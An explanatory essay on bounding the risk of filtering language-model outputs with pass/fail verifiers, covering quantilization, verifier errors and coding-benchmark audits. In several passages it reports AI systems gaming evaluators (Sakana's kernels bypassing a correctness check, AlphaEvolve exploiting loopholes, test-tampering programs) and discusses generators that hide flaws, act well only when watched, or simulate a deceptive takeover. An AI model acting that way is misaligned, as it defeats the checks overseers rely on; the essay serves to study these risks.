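There is some encouraging evidence that real reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues had Starling 7B score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The improbable text from their token-by-token search also suggests light tails, since a system that returned it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. But a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million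 texts, and scores from a timer or a simulator may have quite different errors from a reward model's.

### Turning a grade into a pass mark

The programmer can use a graded score and still have a bound if she converts the score into a pass/fail result. She can do this by accepting every draft at or above a fixed mark. This is filtering, and the pass rate is the share of the generator's drafts that reach the mark. It is also quantilizing, with that share as the fraction q.

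A developer using a pass/fail check should first decide how much it may increase the rate of harmful programs. Suppose the model writes a file-deleting program once in a million drafts, and she will tolerate one in 10,000 among the drafts that pass. She can then accept a multiplier of at most 100. Keeping only the drafts that pass multiplies the rate by at most one divided by the pass rate, so at least 1% of ordinary drafts must pass to guarantee that limit.

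Next she needs the score that 1% of ordinary drafts reach. She asks the model for, say, 1,000 drafts of the same kind of program and times them all, without selecting among them. The tenth-highest score is only a rough estimate, because the sample is small. The true pass rate at that score could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, which would put the multiplier anywhere from about 60 to 200. If she uses the sixteenth-highest score instead, the chance that the true pass rate is below 1% is only about 5%. A larger sample would let her choose a score closer to the one that 1% of drafts reach. If many drafts have exactly the score she chose, counting them all as passes is the cautious choice, because it raises the pass rate.

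Then she fixes the mark and takes the first new draft that reaches it. A mark that moves with the results has no fixed pass rate. If she raised it to the speed of each draft she accepted and kept sampling, after n drafts she would hold the fastest of the n, which is best-of-n. Smaller increases compound, so ten that each halve the pass rate multiply the original multiplier by 1,024. She also needs a new sample whenever the model or the kind of request changes. A mark taken from outside, such as the speed of a competitor's program, has an unknown pass rate until she measures it.

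Sriraman and Block give a procedure that needs no estimate of the mark. It keeps the multiplier at M or below by drawing N drafts, ranking them and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, the programmer would pick at random from the ten fastest. The limit holds exactly because a program with base probability a(x) appears N × a(x) times on average among the drafts, and each appearance has at most an M/N chance of being returned. The program's probability is therefore at most M × a(x). Drawing more drafts makes the ranking more accurate without raising this limit. In best-of-n, the limit equals the number of drafts, so drawing more raises it.

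A pass mark at the top 1% gives the highest average score possible when no output can become more than 100 times as likely as before, even though it doesn't favor the very best outputs over others that pass. Under that limit, the average is highest when the best outputs become 100 times as likely, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is exactly what the pass mark does. With normally distributed scores, the accepted outputs average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100, which has the same limit.

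The comparison reverses if the limit is on KL divergence. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats, and a pass mark with the same divergence would accept the top 2.7%, with an average score of only 2.31. For someone worried mainly about rare disasters, the multiplier is the better measure, and the pass mark is preferable by that measure.

### When the score is the goal

All of this assumes that the score is a proxy for what the programmer wants. If the score measures exactly what she wants, an upper limit on selection only prevents her from getting more of it.

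Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds further versions from the high scorers. One of its tasks was to find a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. The score is the number of multiplications, and anyone can check by algebra that the method works. A method with 48 is better than one with 49, however improbable it was. Accepting any output above a pass mark set at the top 1% of what a language model writes unaided would almost certainly not have found it.

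A search of this kind also has no simple bound. Each round builds on the best programs from the previous one, so the generator keeps changing, and neither −ln A nor the best-of-n formula describes the total selection.

The benefit of maximizing a score depends on how good the evaluator is. The mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in 2025. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several, but they also reported that it exploited loopholes in their evaluators. For instance, if an evaluator tests a condition at only a finite set of points when it should hold everywhere, the search could find a function that breaks the condition between those points. In mathematics, unlike in most fields, a person can guard against this by proving or exactly verifying the winning answer after the search.

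Speed scores for software are harder to trust. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common implementations, but outside users soon found that some kernels did not do what it claimed. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

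The evaluation included a pass/fail check for correctness, but ranking by speed favored programs that passed the check without doing the work, since skipping the work makes a kernel faster. Suppose that a generator wrote such a kernel once in 10,000 attempts, and that half of all its kernels passed the check. A pass/fail filter would return a cheating kernel about once in 5,000 selections, while picking the fastest of 10,000 candidates would return one over half the time.

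## Judging whether the generator and its pass rate make the bound useful

A filter limits risk only relative to the generator. If an ordinary draft has probability p of being catastrophic, and a fraction A of drafts pass, then a draft that passes has probability at most p/A of being catastrophic. The programmer needs to know both p and A to judge whether that limit is low enough to rely on. In the table, p is one in a million, as for the file-deleting program.

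| Pass rate | Multiplier | Highest risk in a program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | No protection |

In the last row, passing drafts are as rare as file-deleting drafts, so they could be the same drafts. This might happen if she demanded a speed that no program can reach by actually sorting. The bound is informative only when A is greater than p.

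A good average record does not show that the base risk is low. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to hidden effects, meaning effects that the score leaves out, which can be good or bad. Suppose a program's hidden effects are never worth more than c, and average −k or better over ordinary drafts. The proof uses only the multiplier, so it also covers a filter, after which the average can be as low as

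−( k + (1 − A)c ) / A

With k = 0, c = 1 and A = 0.01, the bound is −99. A generator reaches it if 99 drafts in 100 have a hidden benefit of 1, the other has a hidden harm of 99, and the filter accepts only the harmful ones. The average before filtering is zero, so it gives no sign of the harm.

### What sampling can establish

The programmer can estimate the pass rate by running her test suite on drafts as the model writes them, but she needs to see a fair number of passes. If the first pass comes on the 1,000th draft, the natural guess is a pass rate of 0.001. But at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 0.00005, which would mean a multiplier of about 20,000. If nothing has passed yet, she has no lower limit on A and therefore no bound.

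To estimate the base risk, she has to examine drafts before filtering. Suppose she examines N of them and finds no catastrophe. If the base risk is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. She can say with 95% confidence that the base risk is at most 3/N, and that the risk after filtering is at most

3 / (N × A)

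With 10,000 clean drafts and a pass rate of 0.01, this limit is 3%. She would need 3 million clean drafts to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

She could get the same limit with less work by examining only the drafts that pass. About 100 of the 10,000 would pass, and if all 100 were clean, the rule of three would again give 3%. However, that limit would apply only to the test suite that selected those drafts. The limit from the unfiltered sample also holds for any other filter that passes at least 1% of drafts for that kind of request, including tests written later.

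Either way, the draws must be independent and made under the same conditions in which she will use the programs. *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a post by Adam Jermyn, mentions a simulated agent that misbehaves only when a hash of the day's date (a scrambled code computed from it) ends in certain characters. Drafts collected on other days would never reveal this, however many she examined. She must also be able to recognize a catastrophic program when she reads one.

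Requests differ in risk as well as in difficulty, so dividing the average base risk by the average pass rate can give a limit that is far too low. Suppose one request in a thousand has a base risk of 0.001 and a pass rate of 0.001, while the rest carry no risk and have a pass rate of 0.5. The average base risk is one in a million and the average pass rate is about 0.5, so dividing them gives a limit of about two in a million. But on the risky request, every passing draft could be catastrophic, so the correct limit across all requests is 1 in 1,000, which is about 500 times higher.

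Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions, so a test set may contain none of the risky requests that a deployed model will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast harmful outputs in deployment from a much smaller test set. They estimated the probability of a harmful output for each test request, which can be above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They then took the ten highest probabilities and fitted a line relating a transformed version of each to the logarithm of how rare such a request was. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst request in a much larger set.

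Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all settings tested, the method underestimated the worst request's probability 34% of the time. It also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. A tenfold error in the base risk becomes a tenfold error in p/A, so such a forecast is better suited to warning a developer about a risky deployment than to certifying that a deployment is safe.

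A commenter on another of Jermyn's posts objected that the guarantee for quantilizers disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. The guarantee needs only a finite average harm under the base distribution. But if harm has no limit, one draft in a billion could account for most of that average, and no realistic sample would contain it. The programmer gets a more reliable bound if she defines a catastrophe as an event and limits its probability, however much harm it would do.

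### Adding up over many tasks

A limit that seems strict for one program may be loose for a year's work. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The risk of at least one catastrophe over several tasks is therefore at most the sum of p/A over those tasks.

With a base risk of one in a million, a thousand easy tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 add at most 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, while ten hard tasks with a pass rate of 0.001 add up to 1 percentage point. A programmer with a fixed limit on total risk should therefore look first at her few hardest requests.

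The union bound holds whether or not the tasks are independent. If the chance of catastrophe on each task is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 10% over 1,000 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. This is less overcautious than it seems, because if the tasks were independent and each had a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks would be 63%.

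To keep the total risk over 10,000 tasks below 1%, the programmer must keep the risk per task below one in a million. At a pass rate of 0.2, the base risk can be at most one in 5 million, and she would need 15 million clean drafts to establish that by sampling.

The base risk of a later task can also depend on what she selected earlier. If one program has already removed the backups, a later program that overwrites the customer file does far more damage. She has to measure each task's risk in the circumstances in which the task will arise. MIRI acknowledged a related weakness when it announced Taylor's work, noting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. (Filtering separate steps within one output can be worse still, because the multipliers may multiply.)

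### Hard tasks are expensive and weakly protected

1/A is both the average number of drafts needed for one pass and the multiplier on risk. At a pass rate of 0.001 and one cent per draft, the programmer pays an average of $10 per program and accepts up to a thousand times the base risk. At a pass rate of one in a million, she pays $10,000 per program, and the bound gives no protection against a catastrophe with a base risk of one in a million. A larger budget lets her attempt harder tasks but doesn't restore that protection.

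*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), also by Jermyn, makes this argument about quantilizers built from language models. A model sampled once is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under its base distribution. Sampling more and keeping the best raises both probabilities, but ability increases slowly. Selecting one draft in a thousand provides about 10 bits of selection, and each further bit requires twice as many drafts. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, and that a developer who wanted more ability would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer.

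A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't sample from a generative model, in cases where the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. They were never meant to make the generative model itself safer. This seems right, and it suggests that a pass/fail filter is most useful for making a model reliable on tasks it can already do fairly often. At a pass rate of 0.2, it takes five drafts on average to get a program that passes its tests, and the risk is at most five times the risk without the filter.

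The generator's outputs also need some variety. A model that writes almost the same program every time will pass nearly always or almost never on a given request, and if it fails, asking again won't help.

### When the generator does the optimizing

The obvious way to raise a low pass rate is to use a stronger model. If that raises A from 0.001 to 0.5, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to 2, so the limit on risk is lower as long as the new model's base risk is less than 500 times the old one's.

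Such an increase is possible, depending on how the new model gets its passes. It may know more about sorting, or it may write a thousand candidate programs out of sight, time them, and hand over the fastest. In the second case, each draft the programmer receives is already the result of best-of-1,000 selection, and a program that the old model wrote once in a million drafts could turn up once in a thousand. If nearly all of these drafts pass her test suite, the filter's own divergence, −ln A, is close to zero. An auditor who looked only at that number would report almost no selection, because the selection happened before the drafts reached the filter.

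The bound still holds relative to the new model's base risk, but the evidence she collected about the old model no longer applies. She has to examine the new model's drafts from scratch, and do so again after further training, a new prompt, or a change in how long the model reasons before answering.

In the extreme case, the generator works against the programmer, for example by putting a hidden flaw in most of the programs it writes. The base risk is then close to 1, so p/A gives no protection at any pass rate, and she is protected only if the verifier rejects the flawed programs. A generator that behaves well only while someone is examining it is worse, because the programmer will measure a low base risk and rely on a bound that doesn't hold.

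### Is a filter an optimizer with a short output?

One critic argued in an online forum that a q-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer that has to describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure too.

Suppose the base distribution is like random computer code, so that any strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. Then a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to n-bit descriptions can each match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits. The best strategy with an n-bit description makes up about 1/2ⁿ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q set to that fraction does at least as well. Conversely, a fixed pseudo-random procedure can list samples from the base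 distribution. One of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 1/2ⁿ, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to give its position in the list.

How small q must be for a quantilizer to accomplish anything depends heavily on the base distribution. A commenter gave the example of a robot that makes coffee. Almost all random motor signals would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random signals would need a minute q. If the robot instead imitates people who make coffee by remote control and succeed half the time, the top 25% of their attempts is enough. That corresponds to an optimizer with 2 bits of output, which are harmless if the imitations are, because they only select among imitations of a person.

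The second half applies to any generator, but an optimizer that can only pick a position in a list of samples is performing best-of-n. Its multiplier is at most the length of the list, so it has a limit on risk much like the filter's. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits. A filter with a pass rate of 0.001 supplies 10 bits of selection, and the remaining 10 bits correspond to the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the table. The objection succeeds when the filter's bits match the catastrophe's surprisal, as in the table's last row. The objection is weak for a filter with a pass rate of 0.2, which supplies 2.3 bits.

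### Asking for rare achievements

Another worry is that a very rare success may have a harmful explanation. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a model that predicts future observations of the world, given an event that the user specifies. Suppose the event is that next year someone publishes what appears to be a perfect solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. People are unlikely to manage that so soon, so the condition makes it much more plausible that a deceptive AI system has taken over and is pretending to have solved the problem. The model may then write what such a system would write.

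When very few outputs pass the verifier, even rare fakes can make up most of those that do. Suppose the model produces a real solution once in 10 million attempts and a convincing, harmful fake once in a million, and the verifier accepts both. About 91% of the passing outputs are then fake. If the model instead produced real solutions once in ten attempts, and fakes still once in a million, only about 1 in 100,000 passing outputs would be fake.

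A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* expected that if a future is very improbable given the world as it is, more of its probability will usually come from other, possibly dangerous pasts. Another participant asked why a deceptive AI system should be a likelier explanation than people doing something unusual. The answer may vary with the task, and it matters because making a task harder raises the share of fakes only if real successes become rare faster than fakes do.

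Defenders of conditioning had two main replies. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) points out that a conditioned model returns the worlds that satisfy the condition in proportion to their prior probability, which may make it safer than an optimizer. Filtering also preserves these proportions, but that doesn't help when the dangerous worlds are more likely. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) judged the risk of a manipulative simulation very low at the time, and worth accepting to reduce other dangers. That estimate of the base risk was for 2022 models, and later models need their own estimates.

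Someone who filters drafts can tell when a pass is rare, because she has to generate about a million drafts to get a one-in-a-million pass. With a prompt, she may move the model just as far from its ordinary output in a single request, without any such sign that she has done so. For example, she might tell it that the program's author has solved dozens of famous open problems. She should treat the prompt as part of the generator and measure both p and A with the prompt in place.

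### Imitating people who would never do it

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why developers cannot conclude that a model is safe just because it learned from people who behave safely, even if it imitates those people very well.

Suppose human programmers never write a program that deletes the customer file, while a model trained on their work does so once in a million drafts and otherwise matches them exactly. The divergence KL(humans‖model) is about 0.000001 nats, but KL(model‖humans) is infinite because the model sometimes does what the humans never do. Training an imitator reduces KL(humans‖model), which heavily penalizes leaving out things that people do but barely penalizes adding things that they don't. A system can therefore stay very close to a model that is itself very close to the humans and still do things that no human would.

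Their main theorem explains why such a gap is hard to close with more data. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the counterpart gets at least 1/2^Δ times the original's weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. Once the event happens, the imitator must give the new behaviour a probability of at least roughly 1/2^Δ, even if the people it learned from would never act that way. More data rules out some events as triggers, but simple new events keep occurring.

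This sets a lower bound on the base risk. If the switch takes 20 bits, the lower bound is about one in a million, and a filter can raise it by at most a factor of 1/A. The idealized imitator is not a realistic algorithm, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for any actual language model.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a system trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, which received reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The training limited the teacher's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies,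 after which Mixtral itself was likely to continue the silence. With 10 nats, the teacher shifted somewhat towards this behaviour. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated ordinary Mixtral above the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

A filter with a divergence of 10 nats would have a multiplier of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The trained system was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the human data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model.

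But their system was an optimizer with a limit on KL divergence, and such an optimizer can make a rare output far more likely than a filter with the same divergence can. The experiment shows how an optimizer can find and amplify a simple, bad behaviour. A filter doesn't search for that behaviour, but at a pass rate of 1 in 22,000 it offers little protection either. The lesson about evidence applies fully to filters too. The conduct of the people a model learned from does not establish the model's base risk, so the programmer has to examine what the model itself writes.

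Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the humans is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the humans to take an action. Even after filtering, there would then be a limit on how much more likely an output could be than it is from the humans, and anything they would never do would keep a probability of zero.

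Requests for help would lower the pass rate, because each one is a draw that produces no passing program. An earlier proof shows that these requests become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

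## Allowing for errors in the verifier

The filter bound limits how far selection can move the generator's distribution, but it does not guarantee that a passing program is correct. To know how often passing programs are correct, the programmer needs a separate calculation that includes the verifier's errors.

A verifier can err by accepting a bad output (a false pass) or rejecting a good one (a false fail). A false pass can happen when, for example, the test suite leaves out an unusual input, a program interferes with the tests, or a proof checker accepts a correct proof of a mistaken specification.

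### How often a pass means success

Let r be the base success rate, the share of the generator's drafts that are correct. Let t be the true-pass rate, the share of correct drafts that pass, and e the false-pass rate, the share of wrong drafts that pass. The pass rate is then

A = r t + (1 − r) e

and the share of passing drafts that are correct is

r t / ( r t + (1 − r) e )

Suppose that on a hard request the model writes a correct program once in a thousand drafts. The test suite accepts every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, 100 are correct and all of them pass, while 999 of the 99,900 wrong drafts also pass. About 9% of the 1,099 passing programs are therefore correct.

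Drawing more drafts does not raise that share. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the probability of ending up with a correct program after at most N drafts as that share multiplied by 1 − (1 − A)ᴺ. The chance that the model has written at least one correct program is 63% after 1,000 drafts and over 99% after 5,000, but the programmer's chance of ending up with a correct one is 9% in both cases.

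The filter bound holds throughout this example. The pass rate is 0.011, so the multiplier is 91 and the divergence is 4.5 nats. If one draft in a million deletes the customer file, such programs can make up at most about 1 in 11,000 of the passing programs. But the bound puts no useful limit on ordinary wrong programs, because they make up 99.9% of the drafts and 91 times that is far more than 100%.

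A perfect verifier would have a pass rate of 0.001 on this request and a divergence of 6.9 nats. The false passes lower the divergence, so an auditor who compared the two verifiers by divergence alone would prefer the worse one.

The formula is easier to use as odds. A pass multiplies a draft's odds of being correct by t/e, which is 100 in this example, so the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:10. For 99% of passing programs to be correct on this request, t/e would have to be about 100,000, so the programmer's tests could accept at most one in every 100,000 wrong programs.

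The next table keeps the same test suite and varies the difficulty of the request.

| Base success rate | Pass rate | Multiplier | Correct programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 99 | 1% |

The pass rate stops falling on the hardest requests because almost every pass is a false positive. A programmer who watches only the pass rate would see little difference between the last two rows.

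For this reason, a verifier's accuracy on a balanced test set can be misleading. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of a verifier on 200 cases, half meant to be valid and half invalid. Compared with human judgments, the verifier made two false passes and two false fails, a rate of 2% for each, and 98% of its passes were correct. With a base success rate of 0.001, the same error rates would make fewer than 5% of passes correct. Two false passes in about 100 invalid cases are also compatible with an actual false-pass rate from 0.2% to 7%.

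False fails usually do less damage than false passes. If a verifier never accepts a wrong program, every pass is correct, and false fails only mean that the programmer has to draw more drafts, unless the verifier rejects every correct program for a request, in which case she gets nothing. If the verifier also accepts some wrong programs, false fails lower the share of passes that are correct. If the test suite in the example rejected half of the correct programs, that share would fall from 9% to 5%.

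### Resampling against weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on real programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short tasks with unit tests, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many additional tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests. Their models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. They collected at least 200 drafts per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

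Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt from GPT-4o, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

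The formula predicts much of this pattern, since a weaker model has a lower base success rate. But Iyengar found that tests catch a weaker model's mistakes more often. The false-pass rate rose as generators became more capable, on the same two benchmarks and on a third, CodeContests. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. About 71% of the weak model's passes are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The programmer can't assume that a false-pass rate she measured with one generator will apply to another.

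Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many drafts are worth trying. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of tasks as easy and 42% as hard, with base success rates of 0.87 and 0.13. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, 96% of the programs that pass on easy tasks are correct, but only 37% of those that pass on hard tasks are. The programmer doesn't know which kind of task she has, but each failed draft makes it more likely that the task is hard.

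| Draft that passes first | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1st | 84% |
| 2nd | 58% |
| 3rd | 42% |
| 4th | 38% |

If a wrong program does her as much harm as a correct one does good, she should stop after two drafts, because a third draft that passed would more likely be wrong than right. If the harm is ten times as great, a passing draft would have to be correct 91% of the time to be worth accepting, and she should not use this model with these tests at all. Both conclusions hold even if drafts are free.

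Stroebl and colleagues found in a direct simulation with four models that the best limit was never more than five drafts when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one. The limit varied, though, as false passes increased more gradually with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command families, and many more drafts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The experiments covered only short coding tasks with human-written tests and had no false fails, though tests written by a language model would probably add some.

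### Pass marks and the verifier's error curve

With a graded verifier, the programmer can lower the false-pass rate by raising the pass mark, but this also rejects more correct programs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the true-pass rate at each false-pass rate, over all possible marks. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for any given request, this curve and the base success rate completely determine the accuracy of both filtering and best-of-n.

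As the mark rises, both error-curve coordinates usually shrink towards zero. The share of correct passes then depends on the curve's slope there, m:

m r / ( m r + 1 − r )

The slope is how many times more likely a correct draft is than a wrong one to earn the very highest scores. With a base success rate of 0.001 and a slope of 100, the limit is again 9%, however strict the pass mark is. The limit is 100% only if some correct drafts score higher than any wrong draft can.

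Best-of-n has the same limit, because the winner of a very large number of drafts also comes from the top of the score range. With fewer drafts, filtering does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of drafts, provided that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being right. Under that condition, drawing more drafts also never makes best-of-n less accurate. When outputs are either right or wrong, heavy selection can lower the true success rate only if some higher scores indicate a lower chance of being right, as with the faulty timer.

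This limit is hard to predict from results with a few drafts. Suppose the base success rate is 0.2, and at a lenient pass mark two verifiers both accept 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. For both, 43% of the drafts that pass are correct. At a stricter pass mark, both accept 1% of wrong drafts, but the first accepts 40% of correct drafts and the second accepts 5%. Then 91% of the drafts that pass the first verifier are correct, compared with 56% for the second. Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy with few samples is generally compatible with anything from complete failure to perfect accuracy with many samples.

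They confirmed this with Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500. The verifier was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was nearly the same with different verifiers up to n = 3 and diverged after that. Across all of GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one when few answers were sampled but fell behind when more were. A programmer who plans to accept the top 1% of drafts therefore has to measure the verifier's errors at that threshold, because errors measured at the top 50% come from a different part of the curve.

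### Checking the same output many times

A real verifier may accept a program on one run and reject it on the next, for example because the tests time out on a busy machine or because the verifier is a language model that samples its verdict. Let v(x) now be the probability that output x passes one check. Filtering on a single check gives each output the probability a(x) v(x)/A. No output becomes more than 1/A times as likely as before, so the bound still holds, but −ln A is now an upper limit on the divergence, not its exact value.

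It might seem safer to check every program several times and keep only those that always pass. If the checks are independent, requiring k passes gives each output a weight of

a(x) v(x)ᵏ = a(x) exp( k ln v(x) )

This has the same form as soft best-of-n with many drafts, with ln v(x) as the score and k as the strength of selection. Repeating the check turns a pass/fail verifier into a graded one, and each additional check selects more strongly for a high grade. The grade measures how reliably an output passes, which may have little to do with whether it is correct.

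Suppose that random timeouts make ordinary programs fail 10% of the time, while a program that tampers with the test results always passes. Suppose also that the model writes the tampering program once in a million drafts.

| Passes required | Chance that an ordinary program gets them all | Multiplier | Tampering programs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |
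| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 3 in a million |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36,000 | 4% |
| 131 | 0.0001% | 500,000 | 50% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 1 million | 99.9% |

If one program always passes and another passes 90% of the time but starts out a million times likelier, the first overtakes the second after about 131 rounds, because ln(1,000,000)/(−ln 0.9) is about 131. No single round looks dangerous, but a team could reach this point unintentionally by re-running its tests every night and discarding any program that ever failed.

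Re-running a failed test until it passes causes a different problem, because it raises the false-pass rate. A wrong program that passes 10% of the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

A majority vote among several checks avoids both extremes, but it can still lower the share of passing answers that are correct when different checks make the same mistakes. Suppose a language-model judge accepts every correct answer 80% of the time. A third of wrong answers are persuasive, and it accepts those 60% of the time and the other wrong answers never. If half of all answers are correct, the share is 80% with a single check. With a majority vote over very many checks, every correct answer passes, but so does every persuasive wrong one, and the share falls to 75%. Iyengar proved that, in general, voting lowers this share whenever it raises false passes by a larger factor than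 true passes. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight judges.

Adding more tests from the same source has a similar weakness, because more tests help only if they can catch mistakes that the existing ones miss. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied code requests that contained a false premise, with a pool of 64 candidate programs and a verifier that wrote its own tests. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system picked a wrong program on HumanEval+. On MBPP, the largest number of tests reduced such errors only modestly.

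A programmer can deal with repeated noise by using a deterministic verifier, which always gives the same result for the same output, or by fixing the number of checks in advance. If she decides on ten checks, she can treat all ten as one verifier and measure the pass rate of the whole procedure. In the table, that pass rate is 35% and the multiplier is 2.9. If she adds more checks later, she has to recalculate the bound.

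Neither remedy removes false passes. A wrong program that passes a deterministic test suite once will pass it every time. If a model writes many slight variants of one flawed program, each variant is another chance for a false pass, since one may happen to fail only on inputs the suite doesn't test.

### What audits of real test suites found

Recent audits of coding benchmarks show how often tests written by experienced programmers are wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source projects, in which a model has to fix a reported problem and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests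 required details that the task did not specify, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description.

These are mostly false fails, as expected in an audit of tasks that a model often failed. Such an audit is poorly suited to finding false passes, because tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and therefore less likely to be sampled. The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, not of the whole benchmark.

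OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A correct memorized fix isn't a false pass, but it inflates the base success rate. A programmer who took r from the benchmark would therefore overestimate how often passes are correct on new tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the company did look for tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures count tasks with weak tests, not wrong programs that pass them, so neither is a false-pass rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI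 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The best direct evidence on programs that pass their tests comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be accepted.

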